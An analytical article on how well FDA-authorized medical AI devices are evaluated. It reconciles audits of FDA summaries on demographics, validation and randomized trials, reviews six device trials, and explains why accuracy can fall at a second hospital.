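In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues published a review of demographic reporting for 692 devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, 77.9% of the FDA documents had no demographic data on the patients in the tests. Only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, and 0.9% reported socioeconomic status.

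Lin and colleagues studied almost the same set of devices but found demographic characteristics reported for only 31 (4.5%), compared with the 22.1% implied by the review of 692. They probably counted only summaries with data on race or ethnicity, because they sorted all 31 devices by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, which would be impossible if a summary gave only age and sex. If so, their 4.5% should be compared with the review's 3.6% for race or ethnicity, and the two audits nearly agree. Their headline finding that 95.5% of summaries lacked demographic information would also be too high if age and sex count as demographics.

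The same ambiguity affects a newer audit, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), which covers 168 devices authorized in 2024. The abstract gives the share with demographic data as 15.5%, but this counts only the 26 devices with data on race or ethnicity. Sex appeared in 73 summaries, and 77 (45.8%) included data on sex, race or ethnicity.

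In the audit by Lin and colleagues, 31 devices had data on race or ethnicity. Minorities made up less than 20% of participants for 13 of these devices, between 20% and 50% for nine, and more than half for nine. The paper concludes that minority groups were underrepresented. That may be true of many tests, but 31 devices with such varied proportions are weak evidence for it.

Companies report patients' ages more often than their race. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found ages in the summaries of 242 of 876 devices (27.6%). They focused on the 149 devices labeled for use in children. The makers of 28 reported tests that included children, while the summaries for 99 didn't show whether any children took part.

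The remaining 22 devices are the clearest problem because their makers tested them only on adults, so poor reporting can't explain the missing evidence on children. An algorithm that measures adult hearts or bones may be less accurate in a small child. According to Brewster and colleagues, the FDA does not require companies to specify whether their tests included children.

An earlier count by the health news outlet STAT covered 161 AI products from 2012 to 2020. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* reports that 73 of these products had public documents showing how much patient data the company used for validation. Thirteen had a breakdown by gender and seven by race.

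A company may describe its patients without reporting how well the device worked for each group. Wu and colleagues found results for demographic subgroups in 17 of 130 summaries (13%). Lin and colleagues found them for 60 of 691 devices (8.7%): 49 by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, five by body mass index and one by skin tone. Skin tone matters for devices that shine light through the skin or photograph it, but not for CT scanners.

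Windecker and colleagues report higher numbers, with data by sex for 145 devices and by age for 117. They give these as 28.7% and 23.2% of the 505 devices with a clinical study; the shares of all 903 devices are 16.1% and 13.0%. It isn't entirely clear whether a summary had to give the device's accuracy for men and women separately, or just the number of each. If a count was enough, that would explain much of the difference from the other two audits.

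### Why 3 of 691 and 3 of 1,357 are different measures

The audit by Lin and colleagues counted 3 of 691 devices and the study by Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 3 of 1,357, but a device could qualify for one count without qualifying for the other. The two figures therefore don't show that the share halved because the number of devices doubled with no new trials.

Suppose a company tests a heart monitor on old hospital records, and its FDA summary reports how many patients survived. The device would count in the audit of summaries, which accepted a patient outcome from any kind of study, but not in the 2026 study, which required a registered trial.

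Another company might get its device authorized after an ordinary accuracy test and then register a trial with deaths as the primary endpoint. The FDA summary would contain nothing about patient outcomes because it was written before the trial, but the device could still count in the 2026 study if the search found the trial.

Anyone can look up the first three devices in the dataset that Lin and colleagues put online, but the article on the 2026 study doesn't name the other three.

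The earlier count is also in some doubt. When Lin and colleagues compare older and newer devices, they report that 33 had data on "clinical" outcomes. Their methods section describes clinical metrics as patient outcomes, efficiency and cost. Only three devices had data on patient outcomes and five on efficiency, so at least 25 would need to have had cost data, which seems unlikely in documents about safety and effectiveness. The researchers may have used a broader definition for the comparison, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

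### What a missing detail can mean

A gap in a summary can mean that the company didn't run a test or didn't disclose it, but some gaps can only be missing disclosure. Windecker and colleagues found 259 devices with a clinical study but no stated design. Every study has a design, so in each case the company or the FDA had information that the public documents lacked. Likewise, the orthopaedic audit found six devices with a retrospective test but no reported number of participants, which the companies must have known.

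The summaries often omit the main results too. Lin and colleagues found sensitivity in 24.0% of summaries, specificity in 22.0% and AUC in 6.2%. These measures don't apply to devices that don't make a diagnosis, but such devices can hardly account for all of the gaps, because much of the list is diagnostic software.

Windecker and colleagues found that many of the devices with published figures performed well, scoring above 0.80 on sensitivity, specificity or AUC. But companies with weaker results may be less likely to publish them. A few devices had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity. This can happen when software separates sick from healthy patients well overall, but the company sets the alarm threshold badly or accepts one type of error to avoid the other.

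For other gaps, the audits can only give a range. The lower figure in the table below counts only devices whose documents show the feature. The upper figure assumes that every device with missing information also had the feature.

| Feature | Audit | Shown in the documents | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-site testing | Wu and colleagues | 37 of 130 (28%) | 126 of 130 (97%) |
| Prospective data | Lin and colleagues | 53 of 691 (8%) | 439 of 691 (64%) |
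| Any clinical study | Windecker and colleagues | 505 of 903 (56%) | 685 of 903 (76%) |

Readers can learn very little from the 2021 audit about how many companies tested at more than one hospital, because the limits for multi-site testing are so wide. The audit is much better evidence of what a doctor could have learned from the public documents.

Krista Chen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins audited 24 devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, 20 of which measure the volume of brain structures, according to HMP Global Learning Network. They checked both FDA summaries and peer-reviewed articles for, among other things, external validation, meaning a test on data from outside the set used to build the model. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* reports that they found such data in the summaries of two devices and in journal articles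 for 10. At least eight devices therefore had external validation data that their FDA summaries left out.

This doesn't prove that the companies withheld those tests from their summaries, because researchers may have run some of them after authorization or on a different version of the software. Windecker and colleagues searched only the FDA's website, partly because it would have been hard to show that a published study had contributed to the FDA's decision.

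The true share of devices tested prospectively is probably much closer to 8% than to 64%. Companies have good reason to mention a prospective study they paid for and less reason to state that their data were retrospective, so the 386 summaries that give no date for the data probably include many that describe archived scans. This argument is weaker for multi-site testing, because archived scans from a second hospital are fairly cheap to obtain and a company might not think the number of hospitals worth mentioning in a short summary.

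## Published studies: literature audits and randomized trials

Doctors and universities often publish studies of a device after hospitals have bought it, too late to appear in its FDA summary. Audits of published studies should therefore find some evidence that is missing from both the summaries and the FDA pages that the August 2026 study searched for trial numbers.

### An audit of 521 authorizations

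In August 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues published a commentary in Nature Medicine on 521 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2022. The FDA's current list has 637 entries for those years, so the audit covered roughly four-fifths of them. The team recorded whether anyone had tested each device on real patient data, which they called clinical validation, and the type of study.

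AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds* reports that 226 devices had no published clinical validation, 144 had retrospective validation, 148 had prospective validation and 22 had a randomized trial. These numbers add up to 540, which is 19 more than the total of 521 devices. According to MedTech Dive, the 22 devices with randomized trials are among the 148 with prospective validation. Counting them once gives 518, and neither outlet accounts for the other three devices.

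| Type of validation | Devices | Share of 521 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 144 | 27.6% |
| Prospective, not randomized | 126 | 24.2% |
| Randomized trial | 22 | 4.2% |
| None published | 226 | 43.4% |
| Unexplained | 3 | 0.6% |

The 43% of devices without validation (226 of 521) is close to the 44% for which Windecker and colleagues could not confirm a clinical study from the FDA's website. Both groups are probably a mix of untested devices and devices with unclear records. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that many of the devices "legally did not need" validation data, but argued that its absence could still slow adoption. About a quarter of the 521 devices work with hospital image archives, and some of those may only store or sort scans.

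The share with prospective validation, 28%, is much harder to reconcile with the other audits. Lin and colleagues found prospective data for 53 of 691 devices (8%), and nearly all of the 521 devices should be among those 691. So at least about 95 devices count as prospectively tested in one audit but not the other.

Much of the gap is probably explained by the North Carolina team's broad definition of prospective validation, which included any test in patient care or on data collected after a study began. Chouffani El Fassi gave the example of a doctor who tries an AI-tuned ultrasound probe on a patient and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5. Such a test can be worthwhile. When cardiologists tried an algorithm for detecting worsening heart failure that Chouffani El Fassi was working on with a Duke University team, the team learned that its interface needed improvement. But a satisfaction score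 does not show that patients do better, and a summary might not mention it.

The North Carolina count of 22 randomized trials is more surprising. Lin and colleagues found six in FDA summaries, and Windecker and colleagues found 12. The August 2026 study linked 34 devices to a registered trial, but its abstract describes 62% of the studies as observational, which leaves about 13 that could have been randomized. If the North Carolina count is right, at least nine devices with a randomized trial have none in the 2026 data, even though the 2026 study covered more than twice as many devices. Some of those trials may never have been registered, but that probably doesn't explain all of them.

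### Devices with a peer-reviewed paper

Lin and colleagues searched journals more directly, looking for each of their 691 devices in MEDLINE and Web of Science, two large indexes of research, by the name of the device, manufacturer or institution involved. They ran up to three searches per device and reviewed each paper at least twice to check that it concerned the right product and analyzed its performance.

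Of the 272 devices with at least one paper (39.4%), 160 had one or two papers, 88 had three to nine, and 24 had ten or more. Taking the lowest number in each band gives a minimum of 664 matches between a device and a paper, although one paper can cover several devices.

The 2026 count of 12 in 1,357 is much lower because it includes only papers traced from trial numbers. The choice of index can't explain the difference, since the 2026 team used PubMed, which includes MEDLINE.

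Suppose a university hospital runs a fracture detector on 2,000 old X-rays and publishes the results. A search for the product's name would probably find the paper, but a search by trial number could not, because studies that reread old X-rays aren't registered as trials. Searching by trial number would also miss a paper from a registered trial if its PubMed record left out the number.

The count of 272 could be too low or too high. Device names often change between the FDA application and the journal article, which makes papers hard to match. For instance, someone who searched for "ContaCT" could miss studies of the same stroke software under its later name, Viz LVO. But the team counted each clearance separately, so a paper on one version of a product might be counted for several entries on the FDA list.

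Newer devices were less likely to have a published paper (81 of 254, or 31.9%) than older ones (191 of 437, or 43.7%). Researchers had had less time to study the newer devices, so this doesn't show that companies have become less willing to publish. The audit describes the two groups as devices cleared before 2021 and those cleared from 2021 on. But the FDA's current list has only 346 entries up to the end of 2020, so the older group must include some devices from 2021.

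### Six randomized trials

Another way to test the figure of 3 in 1,357 is to check whether individual randomized trials of FDA-authorized AI devices should have counted. Six trials, two of which found no benefit, show that the answer depends heavily on the primary endpoint.

**Mammography.** MASAI is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that the FDA has cleared as an aid for radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images and helped them spot suspicious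 areas.

The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than standard screening on this measure. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial showed non-inferiority, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

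Radiologists working with the software found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%) with no increase in false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the figures for women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, as 71.1% and 60%. The AI group also needed 44% less reading work, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which by definition are the ones that screening did not find.)

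Whether MASAI tested a patient-centered outcome is debatable. An interval cancer is a serious illness, and the 2026 definition includes major illness. But the software can only help a radiologist find a cancer earlier, not prevent it, so interval cancers mainly measure what screening missed, and the trial's title calls it a "screening-accuracy trial". A strict reviewer would probably want deaths or advanced cancers instead. The reduction in workload may also not carry over to the United States, because a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram there.

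**Stroke alerts.** Viz LVO, the stroke software that began as ContaCT, has also been tested in a randomized trial. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a review of 31 randomized trials of AI for heart disease and stroke. The trial enrolled 243 patients with a blocked brain artery at several US hospitals. Every hospital started without the software and switched it on at a randomly chosen time, which is called a stepped-wedge design.

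Doctors began clot removal 11.2 minutes sooner with the software (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2 minutes). This is a process endpoint, so the trial would not count under the 2026 rule. It is still better evidence than the FDA had in 2018, when the 51 minutes saved on notification came from 44 selected cases. By the estimate the FDA used then, 11.2 minutes would equal about 47 days of healthy life, compared with seven months for the 51 minutes. The hospitals and patients differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the time saved on notification may be lost before treatment starts.

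**Diabetic eye exams.** LumineticsCore checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports a trial in Bangladesh that randomly assigned 105 clinic days to use the AI (51 days, 494 patients) or not (54 days, 499 patients). On days with the AI, each specialist's clinic completed 1.59 patient visits an hour, 40% more than the 1.14 completed on days without it.

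This is useful where there are too few eye doctors, since more people can have an exam. But the primary endpoint, visits per hour, is a process measure, so the result does not directly show whether fewer patients lost their sight.

The Hypotension Prediction Index, from the US company Edwards Lifesciences, warns an anesthesiologist minutes before a patient's blood pressure is likely to fall too low during surgery. Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with kidney damage, so earlier treatment might protect the kidneys.

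Small trials found that the index helps control blood pressure. *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* reports a trial that 60 patients completed. The median score for how far and how long blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg was 0.02 with the index and 0.37 without it. *Year in Review 2025* describes a pilot trial of 150 lung surgery patients in which the index also reduced low blood pressure. Kidney injury did not fall in that trial, occurring in five of 75 patients with the index and three of 71 without it.

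A much larger trial then used kidney injury as its primary endpoint. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) randomized patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analyzed 917 of them. In one group, an index above 80 prompted staff to consider fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. In the other, anesthesiologists followed their usual practice without the index.

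Moderate-to-severe kidney injury occurred in 28 of 459 patients with the index (6.1%) and 32 of 458 without it (7.0%), a difference well within the range of chance. Complications of all kinds were slightly more common with the index (31.9% compared with 29.7%). Five patients died in the index group and four in the other.

This trial probably meets the 2026 definition, because moderate-to-severe kidney injury is a major illness. A strict reviewer might object that doctors diagnose it from blood tests and urine output, which are physiological measurements. The manufacturer did not supply products for the trial or take part in the analysis, and the researchers registered the trial before enrolling anyone.

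The null result has several possible explanations. The researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely staff followed the protocol, so they can't tell whether patients in the index group spent less time with low blood pressure. They may have, but a few minutes less may make no difference to the kidneys. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the confidence interval ran from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. If the true rates were 6.1% and 7.0%, a trial would need about 24,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

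**Irregular heartbeat.** A 2025 trial by Deisenhofer and colleagues, listed by Ong and colleagues, tested software from the French company Volta Medical in 357 people with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Everyone had standard ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue that disturb the rhythm. In one group, the software also guided doctors to further areas to treat. Over 12 months, atrial fibrillation returned in that group at less than a third of the rate in the group that had the standard procedure alone (hazard ratio 0.30).

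Ong and colleagues classify the return of the disease as a hard clinical endpoint. It may or may not qualify under the 2026 definition, because some people notice every episode and others have no symptoms. A separate limitation is that the AI group had more tissue ablated, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the software's guidance from the benefit of more ablation.

**AI stethoscopes.** The largest of the six trials, Kelshiker and colleagues (2026), is also in the review and found no effect. It randomized general practices in the United Kingdom and gave some of them training and AI stethoscopes from the US company Eko. The software checks for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease. The practices had about 1.55 million patients in total, most of whom would never have been examined with the device. New diagnoses of heart failure were 6% less frequent in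 practices with the stethoscopes, a difference that chance could explain. Even a clear success would not have counted in the 2026 study of FDA-authorized devices, because a diagnosis is not a health outcome.

| Device | FDA route | Location | Primary endpoint | Patient-centered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara | 510(k) | Sweden | Interval cancers | Debatable |
| Viz LVO | De Novo | United States | Time to treatment | No |
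| LumineticsCore | De Novo | Bangladesh | Visits per hour | No |
| Hypotension Prediction Index | De Novo | Spain and Jordan | Kidney injury | Probably |
| Volta ablation software | 510(k) | Europe and United States | Return of atrial fibrillation | Debatable |
| Eko AI stethoscope | 510(k) | United Kingdom | New heart failure diagnoses | No |

The routes are those by which each product first reached the US market. Versions used abroad may differ from the ones the FDA authorized.

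### Which trials the 2026 search missed

Three of the six trials were each conducted in a single country outside the United States (Sweden, Bangladesh and the United Kingdom). None of the 34 trials in the 2026 study is classified that way, although the location of one is unclear. If the three products were among the 1,357 devices, the search must have missed at least two of these trials.

One reason may be that some abstracts don't name the product. Gommers and colleagues call the software only "AI" in theirs, and the abstract of the Bangladeshi trial mentions only an FDA-authorized AI. A PubMed search for the product or its maker would probably miss both papers.

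The kidney injury trial should have been easier to find, because its abstract names the product and manufacturer and contains the words "mortality" and "complications", which were among Abulibdeh and colleagues' search terms. It appeared online in January 2025, eleven months before their cutoff. Either it is one of the three outcome trials, or their search did not link a fairly prominent paper to its device. If it is among the 34, it is probably the only one with an academic sponsor, because companies sponsored 32 and another was a partnership.

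MASAI is almost certainly not one of the three. Besides the problem of location, Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the outcome trials they found as having "modest sample sizes", which would be odd for a trial with more than 100,000 women. The timing of its results does not justify leaving it out, because their study accepted registered trials that had not yet reported. The reviewers may have seen MASAI and judged interval cancers to be a surrogate outcome, but then it should still have appeared among the 34.

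The headline count would double from 3 to 6, or 0.4% of devices, if the search missed the kidney, mammography and ablation trials and a generous reviewer accepted all three endpoints. It would stay at 3 if the kidney trial is already in the count and the reviewer rejected the other two.

These six hand-picked trials show that the 2026 count missed some trials, but not how many. They are easy to find because they are large, recent or published in well-known journals. A trial of an obscure product might be missing from both the 2026 count and any list of famous examples.

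A better estimate would require a random sample of the 1,357 devices and a thorough search for each one, covering former product names, foreign registries and papers that mention the software only in their methods section. The sample would have to be large, because if researchers checked 100 devices and found no outcome trials, the true share with trials could still be as high as 3%, or about 40 devices. If they checked 300 and found none, the upper limit would be about 14 devices. This would be a lot of work, but a language model could probably do much of the initial reading, as one did for the FDA summaries.

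### Reviews of randomized trials

Several teams have searched journals for randomized trials of medical AI, whether or not the FDA had authorized the product. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, found 39 trials published up to July 2021. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, examined 65. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review of trials published between January 2015 and April 2025, included 54 but excluded trials conducted only in radiology settings. These totals are a poor measure of growth in the number of trials, because each team used its own inclusion rules.

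Most trials in the three reviews had positive results for AI. The share was 77% in the review by Lam and colleagues, 74% in the October 2026 review (40 of 54, with nine neutral, four mixed and one negative) and 71% in the cardiovascular review by Ong and colleagues (22 of 31).

There are good reasons to discount these success rates. Most of the trials that Lam and colleagues found were small, and only about a fifth had a low risk of bias, according to *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*. In the cardiovascular review, seven of 31 trials had a low risk. Doctors usually know whether they are using the AI, which can affect how they treat patients and record results. Researchers may also take longer to publish failed trials, or never publish them.

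The choice of endpoint matters too. All six cardiovascular trials that measured the length of a procedure or examination found that AI shortened it. Saving time helps a busy hospital, but speed is one of the easiest things for software to improve.

Ong and colleagues found a hard clinical primary endpoint in three of their 31 trials, and the August 2026 study found a patient-centered primary endpoint in three of 34. One team started from medical journals and the other from FDA pages, and they defined these endpoints differently, but both found that about one trial in ten was designed to measure an effect on patients' health. So although the 2026 search missed trials, those it found are probably representative of what trials of these devices tend to measure.

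The exact share again depends on how the endpoints are classified. One trial of automated phone calls for people with atrial fibrillation had a quality-of-life score as its primary endpoint and found no significant improvement. Ong and colleagues did not count this as a hard endpoint, but validated quality-of-life measures count under the 2026 definition. Another trial measured how far people with high blood pressure could walk in six minutes, which might count as daily function. Including both trials would raise the total from three to five.

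Some evidence on outcomes also comes from secondary endpoints, which the 2026 study ignored. Two Chinese trials tested software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, so that fewer people need an invasive test. In the larger trial, with 1,216 patients, the primary endpoint was unnecessary or delayed invasive testing, which fell by 17.9 percentage points. Both trials also recorded heart attacks, deaths and similar events. Ong and colleagues combined these records with those from a third trial, of software that helps doctors treat strokes. Across the three trials, 3.2% of patients in the AI groups had such an event, compared with 4.3% in the other groups. But removing any one trial made the difference statistically insignificant, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

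The strongest outcome trials in the review took place in Taiwan and China. The Taiwanese trial randomized 15,965 hospital patients and used AI to read their electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Patients in the AI group had a 17% lower death rate over the next 90 days, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 30%. The Chinese stroke trial enrolled 21,603 patients, and those in the AI group had a 26% lower rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease within three months. Both trials show that it is feasible to test medical AI in large trials that measure patient outcomes.

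Ong and colleagues do not record whether the FDA had authorized either system, and for many trials this would be hard to find out. Ten of the 31 trials did not describe the type of algorithm, and a missing version number was among the most common reporting gaps. Without a version number, a reader can't be sure which of several authorizations a trial supports, or whether hospitals now use the same software that the researchers tested.

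## Cross-site tests: why one hospital's data can mislead

Software may be less accurate at a hospital than it was in the company's test, even when the hospital runs the same version. Most FDA summaries in the 2021 audit reported no multi-site testing, so buyers of those devices usually couldn't check whether accuracy carried over to a second hospital. Several research groups have studied why it sometimes doesn't.

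### How accuracy falls at a second hospital

A company typically trains image software on thousands of scans, each labeled, for example, "bleed" or "no bleed". The software learns which patterns go with which label and gives every new scan a score. The company then picks a threshold score above which a scan triggers an alarm. If the company tests the software on other scans from the hospital that supplied the training scans, they come from the same machines and similar patients, and the same people probably labeled them. At another hospital, the machines, patients or labelers can differ.

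Scanners are the simplest case, because each manufacturer processes images differently. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used three makes of machine. With the same threshold for all three makes, the software flagged 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% (23 of 35) on Philips machines. Radiologists had caught 33 of those 35, so poor images don't explain the misses.

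The median Philips mammogram scored 3 out of 100, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE, so fewer Philips images reached the threshold of 23. According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A lower threshold for Philips raised the share of cancers flagged to 77.1%, which is still well below the other two. (Blum and colleagues mention a European CE mark for the version they tested, but not FDA clearance.)

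A hospital can also have this problem without changing its scanner. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a regional UK program where the vendor's threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment.

Patients differ between hospitals too. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, found that a brain-bleed detector caught 95.9% of large bleeds but only 75.2% of small ones. At those rates, its overall sensitivity would be about 94% in a hospital where nine in ten bleeds are large, and about 81% in one where only three in ten are.

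Differences in labeling are harder to notice. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network in Indiana. The Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two datasets had stricter labels. The same image could be labeled "pneumonia" in one dataset and "no pneumonia" in another, and no software could match both labels.

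Shortcuts are features that appear alongside a disease in the training images but aren't part of it. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognizing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

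To test whether models use this shortcut, the researchers varied how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training images. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The second model scored much higher on the internal test but was probably worse at finding pneumonia.

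Testing software on a second hospital's archive won't expose every shortcut it has learned. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in one widely used public dataset already had a tube. Software that has learned to look for tubes would do well on any archive of treated patients but miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency room.

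Annalise.ai's authorized detector for collapsed lungs, trained on more than 750,000 X-rays, has shown a related weakness. In a study covered by Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses*, its specificity fell below 80% in some groups of patients with findings that often accompany a collapsed lung, such as rib fractures or signs of chest surgery.

### Disease frequency and false alarms

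As the ContaCT example showed, a larger share of alarms is false where the disease is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

Suppose three hospitals each run 1,000 scans through a brain-bleed detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

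| Scans with a bleed | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The software finds nine in ten bleeds at every hospital. Most of its alarms at the first hospital are correct, but nearly three in four at the third are false, and staff there may start to ignore them.

Zech and colleagues' data include a more extreme case. They set the threshold of their NIH-trained model to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital. Specificity was low at both hospitals (24.7% at NIH and 21.2% at Mount Sinai), but 1.5% of alarms were correct at NIH, compared with 40.1% at Mount Sinai.

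### Three hospitals and three models for collapsed lungs

Wu and colleagues added an experiment to the 2021 audit. They trained three models to detect collapsed lungs, all using a neural network design that was among the best at classifying chest X-rays. One model was trained on patients from NIH, one on patients from Stanford Health Care and one on patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They then tested each model on patients from all three hospitals.

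All three models lost substantial accuracy when tested on data from other sites. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) puts the loss for the Stanford model at almost 10 percent.

The team also compared white and Black patients at Beth Israel. The model trained there had an AUC 0.024 higher for white patients than for Black patients. For the other two models, the gaps were 0.043 and 0.109. The widest gap means that, in pairs of same-race patients where only one had a collapsed lung, the model gave that patient the higher score in about 11 more of every 100 pairs among white patients than among Black patients.

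All three models were tested on the same Beth Israel patients, so the wider gaps must come from the training data or from chance. The policy brief gives no margins of error, which makes chance hard to rule out. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy between hospitals to differences in patient demographics, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of demographics from the effects of scanners, labels or chest tubes.

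The results of Zech and colleagues show why it matters which numbers a reader compares. The table gives the AUC of their pneumonia models.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai model's score seems to drop by 0.085 at NIH, but more than half of that drop arises because the NIH test was harder, since even a model trained at NIH only reaches 0.750 there. The NIH model's score drops by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, where it is 0.107 below the score of the model trained there. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

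The model trained on both hospitals also had an AUC of 0.931 when the researchers pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai test images, far above its result at either hospital alone. It could score higher on the pooled test by telling the hospitals apart. A company could therefore report multi-site testing and a high AUC even if its device performed worse at every individual hospital. The audits of FDA summaries counted sites, which doesn't rule this out.

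According to MedCity News' *FDA-cleared AI devices lack critical information on performance, equity*, Wu's team built its own three models from public X-ray collections rather than testing any of the four products the FDA had then cleared for the same task. The experiment is mainly a warning about training at one hospital. A model trained on images from dozens of hospitals may lose much less accuracy at a new one, even if its FDA summary describes a test at only one hospital.

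### Independent tests of authorized devices

Brain-bleed detectors are among the authorized products that outside researchers have tested most. In one of the largest tests, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran CINA, an FDA-cleared tool from the French company Avicenna.AI, on 61,704 head scans that the VA's national teleradiology program read between January 2023 and February 2024. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2025) reported the test in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* and declared no industry funding.

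*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) found that the CINA software caught 75.6% of the bleeds that radiologists reported, with a specificity of 92.1%. Because only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed, just 21.1% of the alarms were correct. These figures exclude another 3,383 scans (5.5%) for which the software returned an error.

Chavoshi and colleagues tested their brain-bleed detector, which they don't name, on 48,208 scans from a year of use. Its sensitivity was 81.5%, down from 93.6% in the test for FDA clearance.

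That conclusion may be too harsh. The tool missed more bleeds than at clearance, but it also raised fewer false alarms (specificity was 97.4%, compared with 92.3%). If the scores of patients with and without a bleed follow equally wide bell curves, both pairs of sensitivity and specificity figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.98. The tool may have separated the two groups about as well as before, but with an effectively stricter threshold for flagging a bleed.

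Labeling errors could matter even more. The language model GPT-4o used the radiologists' reports to decide which scans showed a bleed, and its specificity was 97% in a check on 100 cases. If it wrongly labeled 1% of the roughly 45,000 bleed-free scans, about 450 of the 3,136 scans labeled as bleeds would not show one, and the tool's true sensitivity could be about 95%. Some of the misses were surely real, but a small labeling error could account for the whole gap.

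Results from other studies are better on average. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies of FDA-authorized brain-bleed tools and found a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 95.8%. The search excluded old bleeds and scans taken after surgery, which probably made the task easier. In Chavoshi's data, sensitivity was 86.8% for fresh bleeds and 66.8% for old ones. Only four of the 15 studies used scans from several medical centers, so we can learn little from these averages about how much a given product's performance varies between hospitals.

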